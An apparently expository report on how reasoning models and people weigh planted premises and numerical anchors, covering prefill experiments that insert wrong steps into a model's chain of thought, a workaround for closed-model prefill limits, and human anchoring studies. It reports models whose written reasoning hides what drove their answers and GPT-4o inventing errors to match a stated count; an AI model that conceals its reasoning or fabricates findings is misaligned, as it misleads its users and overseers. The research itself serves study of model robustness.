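# How reasoning models weigh planted intermediate premises of varying plausibility

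## What a planted premise is and how its influence is measured

A planted premise is a statement, number or reasoning step that an experimenter places where a language model will reason from it. The premise is usually false, and the experimenter knows in what way. To measure its influence, the experimenter compares the model's answers to a question with and without the premise. Researchers have used this method to study how models handle misleading numbers, faulty documents, loaded questions and mistakes in their own working. Many also vary the premise's plausibility, meaning how well it fits what the model has learned or can work out, because a careful reasoner should give a doubtful premise less weight than a credible one.

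### How a reasoning model produces text

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A full answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds. The model cannot delete a token, so whatever it has produced stays in the input and affects every token that follows.

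A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers models that learned to reason at length either through reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn rewards, or from the output of such a model. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 are well-known examples. The reasoning text before the answer is called the chain of thought. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, according to the *Reasoning models* page of OpenAI's developer documentation.

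A chain of thought is ordinary text. The programmer Armin Ronacher illustrated this in August 2026 with gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The model generates its reasoning and its answer by the same token-by-token procedure, writing a marker before each. The surrounding software then sends the two to different places.

### Prefilling

A model has only the text so far to go on, so someone else can write part of it. Prefilling means writing the start of a model's output, which the model then continues. In an example from Anthropic's older documentation, a developer asks for product details as JSON, a structured data format, and supplies the opening brace of the response. The model continues with the data and skips the introductory sentence it would otherwise have written.

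An experimenter can do the same to a chain of thought. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, write the procedure as a function. Leaving out the marker tokens, an ordinary run takes a question q and returns a chain of thought c and an answer a:

f(q) = (c, a)

In a prefilled run the experimenter adds a text e just after the point where the reasoning opens, and the model returns a continuation c′ and an answer a′:

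f(q, e) = (c′, a′)

The complete chain is then e followed by c′. Since nothing else has changed, a systematic difference between a and a′ comes from e. Picking tokens involves chance, so experimenters usually draw many samples. The reasoning should also stay open after the planted text. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) deliberately omits the marker that ends the reasoning, which gives the model a chance to recover.

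The model carries on from e as if it had written e itself because nothing in the sequence of tokens records who wrote them. The computation is the same for a sentence the model generated a moment ago and for an identical sentence that someone pasted in. The model has also learned in training that text tends to continue the way it began. Suppose the reasoning so far reads "3 + 4 = 6, so the six tickets at $10 each cost". The model has to divide its probability between sixty dollars, which follows from the text, and seventy, which follows from the correct sum.

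The position of a text affects how the model treats it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents. They planted the same instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln in three different positions, and the model omitted him each time. When the instruction was in the user's message, the chain of thought attributed the request to the user. When it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing directions, the chain referred to notes belonging to "the assistant". The model continued in the first person and described the omission as its own decision only when the instruction was inside its reasoning. This is a case study of one model, but the wording of the instruction was identical throughout, so position must account for the difference.

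Models can partly tell their own text from other text, so a model may not treat a planted step exactly as if it had written it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from elsewhere. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had learned only to predict text, showed no such gap. Part of the gap comes from an internal signal of surprise, which makes the model less certain of its next prediction when the latest token is one it had considered unlikely. A planted step can therefore make a model less certain even when nothing in the output shows it.

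*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether models detect planted text and whether they resist it. The study used harmless either-or questions, such as a choice between indie and blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer across seven phrasings. It then prefilled text that argued for the opposite choice. A model detected the text if it said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own, and resisted if its final position differed from the planted one. With tampered reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6% (guessing gives 50%) and resisted in 48.6% of cases. It never disowned untampered text, and the strongest prompting tested raised its detection rate to 95%. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). A foreign style mainly affected detection,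 while a clash with the model's own preference mainly affected resistance.

That last result matters for experiments with planted reasoning, since the experimenters often have a different model write the wrong step. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5, and von Recum and colleagues used a Qwen model. The planted step then differs from the reasoning around it in style as well as correctness. If models flag text as foreign mostly because of its style, this difference probably has a modest effect on their final answers, but is unlikely to have none.

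### Where experimenters plant premises

The simplest place to plant a premise is in the question itself. A user can ask for the reasons behind something that never happened, and a cooperative model may supply them. A premise can also appear in a document or tool result supplied with the question. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answer in the reference text for 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, then checked whether models answered from the text or from their own knowledge.

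Other researchers give the model a worked solution and ask it to judge the work. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses 720 mathematical solutions, with errors introduced separately into the reasoning and the answer. One alteration changes only the final answer. Another replaces every occurrence of the correct value with the same wrong number, so the solution stays internally consistent but supports a false result. If the judge accepts more solutions with the second alteration than with the first, it is rewarding consistency.

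The last place to plant a premise is the model's own reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains of thought, cut them at points from 10% to 90% of their length, altered the last remaining step and had the same model continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, likewise change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. They concede that the intervention is artificial but defend it as a stand-in for situations in which a model receives a wrong step from elsewhere: a faulty tool output, a document retrieved mid-reasoning, a subordinate AI agent's reasoning, reasoning that a person has edited, or text from an attacker. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because tool outputs and documents normally arrive with markers that identify them, and the Lincoln case suggests that a model treats labelled text differently from text presented as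 its own.

Planting a step in the reasoning usually requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the experimenter must control the raw sequence of tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models withhold that control. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens and shows developers only a summary. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that prefill the latest response. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that the interface omits the reasoning text by default and ties each block of reasoning to the model that wrote it and to the preceding conversation. Wang and colleagues worked around such limits by prefilling an imitation of a reasoning block in the visible response, and their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 depend on that imitation. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models. What researchers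 know about wrong steps in a model's own reasoning therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and smaller related models, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

### Four meanings of plausibility

Experiments on the "plausibility" or "strength" of a premise vary at least four different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Numerical distance from the truth is the easiest to control. Wu and colleagues multiplied correct values by factors from 0.1 to 10, so a maximum daily dose of 30 mg for the antipsychotic olanzapine became anything from 3 mg to 300 mg. Distance is an imperfect guide to implausibility. An Olympic 100-metre record 1.5 times too long is absurd to anyone who follows athletics, but a village population ten times too large may raise no suspicion. A model also has only its own estimate to compare a value with, and without the document,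 GPT-4o gave the olanzapine limit as 20 mg rather than 30 mg.

A premise can also contradict known facts in a way that can't be measured as a distance from them. Von Recum and colleagues inserted invented mathematical facts. One was that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number you get by writing a 5 in front of it. A line of algebra shows that no two-digit number satisfies this, but the sentence looks like a textbook rule. Wu and colleagues graded the oddness of names by hand, changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

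Hao and colleagues varied the quality of the justification. They planted an instruction to leave Albert Einstein out of a list of great scientists, either because pseudoscientific groups have misused his name or because he was human and the writer hates humans. The hateful version is more forceful as well as less reasonable, although only the reason is meant to differ. It is in capitals and uses "must" where the milder one uses "should".

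That brings in firmness of assertion, which Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied while they held the claim fixed. Their scale has five levels:

- a neutral question about the claim
- a question that expresses a tentative belief in it
- a question that takes it for granted, typically with a mention of existing evidence
- a request for an article in support of it
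- a demand for such an article with citations

The task also changes from the fourth level on, when the user starts asking for advocacy. A model that complies may be responding more to the request than to the claim.

### Uptake, dose-response curves and outcomes

Uptake is the share of cases in which the model's answer follows the planted premise. To measure it, experimenters need to know what the model would have answered without the premise. Von Recum and colleagues therefore kept only problems that all nine of their models had solved unaided, and sampled eight continuations after each intervention to reduce the effect of chance. When the answer is a numerical estimate, researchers measure how far it moves. The anchoring index, for example, divides the difference between the model's estimates under two planted numbers by the difference between those numbers.

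A dose-response curve (the term comes from pharmacology) shows how a premise's influence changes as the experimenter raises its size, implausibility or firmness step by step. The curve may stay flat, rise, fall or change direction, and testing only two levels is not enough to tell these shapes apart.

A wrong step in a chain of thought has three main outcomes. In error propagation, the model continues from the step and ends with a wrong answer. In self-correction, it writes that the step is wrong and repairs it. In silent correction, it reaches the right answer without correcting the error in its written reasoning. Phan and colleagues planted "3 + 4 = 6" in a word problem whose answer is $18. The model's reasoning used the error and concluded with $20, but the model then answered $18, which is a silent correction. An answer of $20 would have been error propagation. If the reasoning had noted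 that 3 + 4 makes 7 and the model had then answered $18, that would have been self-correction.

Jia and Mu call it "silent bypass" when the model resumes the correct reasoning without comment, and this report counts such cases as silent correction. In their work, judgments of whether the error had propagated were more reliable than judgments of whether the model commented on its recovery. Two human annotators agreed about propagation in all 500 sampled cases, but the split between commented and uncommented recovery changed greatly when Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to the model that sorted the results.

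### When following a premise is rational

High uptake does not by itself show that a model reasons badly. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity and hears a figure from a decent source should adopt the figure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises this point about questions on invented quantities, where the planted number is the only information in the prompt and using it is arguably sensible. Judging a model therefore requires comparing how far its answer moved with how far an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge would have moved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the ideal reasoner's shift.

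In this example with invented numbers, a reasoner estimates a quantity at 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A source then reports a number r. The reasoner thinks the source is sound with probability 0.8, in which case its error has a standard deviation of 10. Otherwise, the source reports any number from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability, regardless of the true value.

Consider first a source that is certainly sound. The reasoner weighs the two estimates by their precision, and the report gets a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. The estimate moves four fifths of the way to r. Now add the doubt about the source. A sound source would produce reports scattered around 100 with a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), about 22.4, because the reasoner's uncertainty and the source's error add up. Write N(r) for the height of that bell curve at r. An unsound source has a flat density of 1/1,000.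 Bayes' rule then gives

P(sound | r) = 0.8 × N(r) / [0.8 × N(r) + 0.2 × 0.001]

and the new estimate is

100 + P(sound | r) × 0.8 × (r − 100)

| Report | Probability that the source is sound | Shift if it is sound | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.98 | 16 | 116 |
| 140 | 0.94 | 32 | 130 |
| 160 | 0.66 | 48 | 132 |
| 180 | 0.11 | 64 | 107 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 80 | 100 |

Influence rises and then falls because the shift is the product of two quantities, one growing and the other shrinking. The first is how far the report would move the estimate if believed, which grows linearly. The second is the probability that the source is sound, which hardly changes at first and then collapses, because the bell curve falls exponentially with the square of the distance while the flat density stays constant. The estimate peaks at about 134, when the report is a little above 150. An experimenter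 who tried only 120 and 160 would conclude that larger numbers have more influence, but would conclude the opposite from trying only 160 and 200.

The shape depends on how much the reasoner already knows and how much it trusts the source. If it had no doubt about the source, a report of 200 would move its estimate to 180, and there would be no downturn. If it kept the doubt but had less prior knowledge, with a standard deviation of 60 instead of 20, the same report would move its estimate to about 185. So a model that accepts an implausible number may trust the source too readily, or it may have little prior knowledge of the subject. Wu and colleagues partly address this by recording the probability the model gave to its unaided answer, as a rough measure of its prior knowledge.

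The yardstick fits numbers from a source better than it fits the other kinds of premise. Firmness deserves weight only to the extent that firm speakers are more often right, and a hatred of humans is no evidence about who the great scientists were. The model can work out a sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 for itself, so it doesn't need to weigh the premise at all. Some trust is defensible even here, because rechecking every line of a long problem takes a lot of effort and a competent reasoner's earlier steps are mostly correct. An experimenter who plants a wrong step in a model's reasoning is exploiting this normally justified trust.

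## How people respond to plausible and implausible anchors

In the best-known anchoring experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

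Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and its pull on the estimate anchoring. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the number no weight at all. The anchoring index measures how far people fall short of that:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The gap between the two groups' estimates was a little over a third of the gap between their anchors. The index cannot show which anchor shifted estimates more, because that requires estimates from people who saw no anchor.

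Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a calibration group that estimated each quantity without seeing an anchor. The experimenters used the 15th and 85th percentiles of this group's answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. An anchored estimate can then be restated as a percentile of the unanchored ones, so estimates of river lengths, mountain heights and membership numbers can be compared on one scale. The method also defines plausibility as how common a value is among the guesses of similar people. A value can be plausible in this sense and still be unreasonable, as with the low anchor of 2,000 feet for the height of Mount Everest.

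### Stopping too early

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Their procedure partly built this in, since the instructions told participants to reach an estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. A second experiment avoided the problem by letting people produce their own anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, and the right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and the first few give a larger product when the sequence starts with 8.

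The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later turned the idea into a procedure, at first only for anchors that people supply themselves. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) describe it as a loop in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. Someone who has to guess the freezing point of vodka may think of 0 °C, where water freezes. She tests whether that value seems plausible, shifts it if it doesn't, tests the new value, and stops at the first one that passes. If she would accept anything between −15 and −40 °C, she stops near −15 when she starts from 0, and would stop near −40 if she started from −100. Both answers fall on the side of her acceptable range nearest the anchor.

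If this is right, the pull of an absurd anchor is limited, because moving it further outside the plausible range adds steps to the loop but doesn't change where the loop stops. The width of the range should matter instead, and there is some evidence that it does. Chapman and Johnson (2000) report in *Incorporating the Irrelevant* that George Quattrone and colleagues found larger anchoring effects on questions for which people thought a broad range of answers plausible.

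The idea that people test a value and adjust it until it seems plausible is less able to explain the effect of believable anchors. If the first value already seems plausible, a person has no reason to adjust it and no direction to adjust it in. Yet Northcraft and Neale found in 1987 that people's estimates of a house's value shifted toward the price they were given. The house was actually listed at $74,900, and the four prices used in the study, from $65,900 to $83,900, were all credible.

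Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) propose in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* that people also stop adjusting early because they dislike adjustments that feel extreme. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, the researchers varied irrelevant cues, such as the largest adjustment the task allowed. People were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the maximum. If so, an absurd anchor could keep gaining influence as it becomes more extreme, because correcting for it takes a larger adjustment.

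### Bringing consistent facts to mind

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), attribute anchoring to memory. In their account, called selective accessibility, answering the higher-or-lower question makes information consistent with the anchor easier to recall. For example, to decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person tests the possibility that it is about 3,000 miles long, and so pictures it running from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. When the person then estimates the length, that image comes to mind first and raises the estimate. An anchor of 200 miles would instead have brought to mind the stretch of river in Louisiana.

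The account implies that a number should have little effect on an estimate unless the facts it calls up are relevant to that estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students and two landmarks. Students considered whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, or compared its width with the same numbers. When the estimate concerned the same dimension as the anchor, the mean estimates were 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30.0 metres after the low one, an anchoring index of 0.42. When the dimension changed from height to width or the reverse, the means were 45.0 and 32.3 metres and the index was 0.10. Each mean comes from only about four people, but the pattern was the same for Cologne Cathedral and the pooled difference was statistically significant.

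Selective accessibility alone predicts that an absurd anchor will have a weak effect. Anyone who knows that no river is 25,000 miles long can answer "shorter" without thinking about the Mississippi in particular, so no misleading facts about it come to mind. Strack and Mussweiler suggested a further step, in which a person who rejects an absurd anchor considers the nearest length a river could have, and may then test whether the Mississippi could be that long. This hybrid account predicts a larger effect from absurd anchors than from plausible ones. It also predicts that people given an absurd anchor will answer the higher-or-lower question quickly but make their final estimate slowly.

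### Experiments with absurd anchors

Strack and Mussweiler tested these predictions on 67 students with eight questions, each paired with one of four anchors. The plausible anchors lay about one standard deviation above or below the mean of a calibration group. The absurd anchors lay more than ten standard deviations away, except where that was logically impossible. The table shows the anchors, the mean estimates after the low and high anchors, and the index calculated from these means. Negative years are BC.

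| Question | Plausible anchors | Mean estimates | Index | Absurd anchors | Mean estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter temperature (°C) | −43, −17 | −36.6, −17.1 | 0.75 | −210, 45 | −59.8, −37.2 | 0.09 |
| Length of a whale (m) | 21, 49 | 29.1, 60.1 | 1.11 | 0.2, 900 | 20.5, 141.7 | 0.13 |
| Leonardo da Vinci's birth | 1391, 1698 | 1410, 1544 | 0.43 | −300, 1952 | 1811, 1633 | −0.08 |
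| Altitude of Ulm (m) | 150, 320 | 233, 276 | 0.25 | −1,700, 10,500 | 490, 558 | 0.01 |
| Aristotle's birth | −490, −220 | −363, −298 | 0.24 | −25,000, 1832 | −1,150, −140 | 0.04 |
| Length of the Elbe (km) | 550, 890 | 645, 676 | 0.09 | 25, 45,000 | 285, 10,125 | 0.22 |
| Einstein's first US visit | 1905, 1939 | 1817, 1807 | −0.30 | 1215, 1992 | 1922, 1928 | 0.01 |
| Gandhi's age | 64, 79 | 99.6, 67.9 | −2.11 | 9, 140 | 50.1, 66.7 | 0.13 |

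The last row shows the famous result that people guess Gandhi lived longer after considering 140 than after considering 9. But the believable anchor of 79 produced a mean guess of 67.9, slightly above the 66.7 that followed 140. Raising the anchor by 61 years had no visible effect, as one would expect if an anchor's influence has a limit. The individual rows are noisy because each mean rests on about 17 people, and a mean age of 99.6 after an anchor of 64 must reflect a few wild answers. Some people apparently guessed that the Elbe is tens of thousands of kilometres long, so they did not stop at the edge of any sensible range.

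Strack and Mussweiler converted the answers to standard deviations so they could pool the questions. Estimates after high and low plausible anchors differed by 0.17 standard deviations, and those after high and low absurd anchors by 0.42. They concluded that absurd anchors were at least as effective as plausible ones, which is fair, although the difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance. The response times support the hybrid account more clearly. When the anchor was absurd, people answered the higher-or-lower question about 10% faster but took about 50% longer to give their estimate. This counts against the simplest version of adjustment, in which a person stops at the first value inside the plausible range.

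In further work on impossible anchors (2001), Mussweiler and Strack found that people estimated that Gandhi lived longer after considering whether he died at 214 than after considering whether he died at 86. *What have I just done?* (2015) extends the finding to people's own recent behaviour, which they should know well. Extreme and even nonsensical anchors moved their judgements of it, and anchors affected these judgements at least as much as judgements of other people's behaviour.

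In *The Limits of Anchoring*, Chapman and Johnson (1994) asked people to consider a sum of money, the anchor, and then give the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket. Anchors larger than the top prize still shifted people's prices toward them. In a second experiment, the anchors went up to 28 times the lottery's expected value (its average payout), and the most extreme ones had a proportionally smaller effect.

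Much of the apparent contradiction with Strack and Mussweiler comes from the choice of measure. A seller who would ask $10 without an anchor might raise her price by $3 after an anchor of $20, which is 30% of the distance, and by $8 after an anchor of $280, which is 3% of the distance. The absurd anchor moves her price by more dollars but by a smaller share of the distance. Strack and Mussweiler's data show the same pattern. Their absurd anchors were usually at least about ten times as far apart as the plausible ones, but the pooled gap between estimates was only two and a half times as large, and the index was lower for the absurd anchors in five of the eight questions.

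A result from 2001 is harder to reconcile with theirs. Duane Wegener and colleagues found that extreme anchors had a weaker effect than moderate ones, so that influence rises with distance and then falls. They drew on research on persuasion, where a message too far from what the audience believes can provoke counterarguments and lose its effect. Wegener, Blankenship and colleagues (2010) develop the comparison in *Elaboration and numerical anchoring*, and argue that anchored judgements need not come from the careful hypothesis-testing that selective accessibility assumes. If people treat an anchor as a suggestion from someone, an absurd one should make them trust its source less. Strack and Mussweiler tried only one plausible and one absurd distance on each side, so they could not have distinguished a fall in influence from a levelling off.

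### Replications and failed explanations

The basic anchoring effect has held up well in its usual form, and *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* calls it robust, citing a large replication project by Klein and colleagues (2014). The effect is less dependable when people state what something is worth to them. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated a well-known manipulation and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Chapman and Johnson's lottery results may therefore depend on how they presented the anchors.

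The anchoring effect has held up better than the explanations for it. Röseler and colleagues consider selective accessibility falsified, based on failed replications by Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021). They then tested insufficient adjustment, reasoning that if people move steadily away from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. Across four preregistered studies with 898 participants, time limits had almost no relation to the strength of anchoring (r = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

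The four studies differ in how well they test whether time pressure strengthens anchoring. In the first, people estimated river lengths after seeing anchors of half or double the true value, and half of them had a time limit of about two minutes. Anchoring was very strong, with estimates averaging 1,567 km higher after high anchors. But most people with the limit answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, so they spent roughly as long on each river as the others did, and they did not report feeling more hurried. The fourth study is a much better test. Its 368 participants took 4.2 seconds per question under time pressure and 9.9 seconds without it, and anchoring was no stronger in the hurried group. The other two studies used a visual scale or a choice between two options, and anchoring largely disappeared, so a time limit could change little.

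Röseler and colleagues still consider adjustment possible, but suggest that people may move back towards the anchor as well as away from it, so extra time would not reliably take them further from it. None of their anchors was absurd by Strack and Mussweiler's standard, so their results do not rule out that people given an impossible anchor move in one direction, from that value to the edge of the possible range.

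### Stopping early as a sensible use of effort

Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that insufficient adjustment can be rational, because thinking takes time and each further step improves the estimate by less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person starts at an anchor 100 units from the truth, each step of adjustment halves the remaining error, and a step is worth the time only if it removes more than 5 units. After four steps the error is 6.25 units and a fifth would remove only about 3, so she should stop there, with her estimate still leaning towards the anchor. If a step had to remove more than 20 units to be worth the time, she should stop after two, with an error of 25.

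The same arithmetic applies to absurd anchors. If she starts 800 units away, she should take seven steps, which would again leave an error of 6.25. A person who can tell roughly how far off she is will thus be no more biased by an absurd anchor than by a moderate one, which is a different explanation for a ceiling on bias. But if she settles on four steps before she has any idea of the distance, she ends 50 units out, and her error grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the true value. Neither version predicts less bias from absurd anchors than from moderate ones.

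The argument explains why people stop adjusting, but it explains less well why they start from a number on a wheel when their own first guess would usually be closer. Its main empirical support is an experiment in which Lieder and colleagues penalized participants for taking longer and found that they relied more heavily on anchors. Röseler and colleagues doubt that this result concerns anchoring in the usual sense, because the task differed so much from the standard one. In their own fourth study, hurried participants did not rely more on anchors.

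## Numerical anchors in language models

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose gave the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B anchors for both real and invented quantities. Its median anchoring index was 0.000 on general-knowledge questions, where it typically ignored the anchor, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, where its answers typically landed at or near the anchor. People usually settle somewhere between their own guess and the anchor, and Bose gives a human index of about 0.49 for comparison.

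Bose used invented quantities to guard against contamination, since training data describes the classic anchoring studies and a model may simply reproduce their results. As a further check, Bose varied whether the prompt announced a study of anchoring bias or presented a routine estimation task, and whether it gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. Each combination produced 150 to 160 usable answers. Announcing the study made little difference. With no personality, the index on invented quantities went from 0.951 to 1.010. In Bose's conformity test, by contrast, the model went along with a group's obviously wrong answer only when the prompt named the famous experiment, and then it did so in 83.3% of trials. The anchoring result is therefore probably not an imitation of a textbook finding.

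### The missing middle range

Bose concludes that the model lacks the middle range found in people, who rely partly on the anchor when they have partial knowledge. In the earlier Bayesian example, the reasoner moved four fifths of the way to a trusted source's number, which is an anchoring index of 0.8. The index would be 0 if the reasoner already knew the answer, close to 1 if it had no idea, and about 0.49 if its own estimate and the source were almost equally precise. The results for gpt-oss-120B are therefore about what an ideal reasoner that trusted the anchor would produce when it either knew the answer or had no idea.

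The results show little about what happens between the two extremes. A model that recalls a fact gives the same number after either anchor, and for an invented commodity it has nothing to recall. To show that the middle range is really missing, researchers would need to ask questions whose answers the model knows only roughly. Bose acknowledges that the design allows for such questions but that the experiment did not include them.

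In 3 to 4% of cases, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor for an invented quantity and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. Presumably it still had some information about how large a quantity of that kind could be. The median does not reflect these cases, so an index near 1 does not mean that the model would accept any number.

### Confidence and correctness

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman looked more directly at which answer a model favours, and how strongly, before it sees the anchor. Their main finding, as summarized in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), is that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when they are unsure but right. A model's resistance depends on how strongly it favours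 its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

A calculation with made-up figures shows how this could happen. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of the answer that matches it by about 7.4, whether or not that answer is correct. A confident model gives 98% of its probability to its own answer and 1% to the anchor's value. The anchor raises that 1% to about 7%, and the model's answer stays the same. An unsure model gives 40% to its own answer, 20% to the anchor's value and the rest to other values. The anchor raises that 20% to about 65%, which makes its value the most likely answer.

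An ideal reasoner would also shift more when it was less sure, but only toward an informative number. Owusu and colleagues tested models with uninformative ones. They turned 100 estimation questions from human anchoring studies into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and began each with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on the anchor. The control version replaced the number with an equally long string of Xs, measured in tokens. All four models they tested shifted toward the anchors. The shifts correspond to an anchoring index of roughly 0.25 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 for the version trained to follow instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are about 0.08 and 0.09. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made Qwen more susceptible and hardly changed Llama.

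### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, varied the stated source of a numerical anchor. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. One version of each prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. A model that cannot recall the answer should ignore the number when it is described as random and rely on it when it is attributed to the reference source, while a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore it in both cases.

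Since the anchors are ratios of the truth, Jhang calculates the index from logarithms:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, so the denominator is always about ln 2.25, or 0.81. If a model estimates 120 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one, the numerator is ln(120/90), about 0.29, and the index is 0.35. Because the index uses logarithms, an error of a given percentage counts equally for small and large quantities.

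With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.946 for random anchors across the 50 questions. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically more than twice those after the low one, although it was told the numbers were random. The index for gpt-oss-120B was 0.039, a difference of about 3% between the two sets of estimates. The mean indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small, and the planned statistical tests found no significant effect of random anchors for gpt-oss or Sonnet. Jhang reports the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash without a formal test because both answered too many of the questions correctly in a trial run. Changing the source from random to reliable did not affect the models uniformly.

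Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, on the theory that a wider set of candidates might weaken the anchor's effect. The index fell to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B, which was strongly anchored, but rose to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120B, so the format can evidently increase anchoring in a model that showed little of it before.

### Bias or sensible use of evidence

Qwen3-8B's use of random numbers is clearly a bias. For the invented commodities, the anchor was the only evidence gpt-oss-120B had, and Bose gives equal weight to two explanations, that the model used the anchor sensibly and that it mechanically adopts numbers. Using the anchor could be sensible because someone who asks whether a price is above or below 40 probably has a reason for choosing 40. An invented quantity with an openly random anchor would help distinguish these explanations, because an ideal reasoner would ignore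 the anchor. Bose used invented quantities, and Jhang used random numbers but asked only about real quantities.

In some experiments the prompt practically requires the model to use the anchor. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, present their anchors as hints that may or may not be relevant and ask for an educated guess based on the information provided. Their template also begins the model's reply with a statement that the answer is based on that information. A model that moves toward the hint is therefore roughly following instructions.

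The same ambiguity affects a task in which the model could check the number itself. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, and told them that each passage contained exactly two more or two fewer errors than it did. For the four GPT and Claude models, the reported count moved by 82 to 94% of the difference between the two stated numbers. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many without a stated number, but matched the inflated number every time it was given one. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error without a stated number. When told there were six, it repeated that error and invented five more.

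The two Gemini models moved by only 4 to 5% of the difference. They also reported too few errors whatever the prompt said, so the small shift may reflect a tendency to list few errors rather than resistance to the number. Yang does not claim to separate anchoring from obedience, and obedience is a likely explanation because the prompt states the count as a fact and then asks for the errors. Being able to check the count does not protect a model that treats it as part of the assignment, although even an obedient model could have replied that it found only four errors.

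### Anchor distance and other experimental choices

Jhang used a single distance from the truth, so the results cannot show whether a more extreme anchor would have had more influence or less. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, did vary distance, in a demonstration of how much the outcome depends on the experimenter's choices. The design combines

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
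- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or neither)
- three anchor distances
- three ways of delivering the anchor (in a comparison question, embedded in the text or as an incidental mention)
- five questions
- two rules for outliers

This makes 2,430 specifications, each defensible as a reasonable anchoring experiment. The index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Typical human results lie between 0.3 and 0.6. By choosing among the specifications, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even show the preferred result in three model families, making it appear robust.

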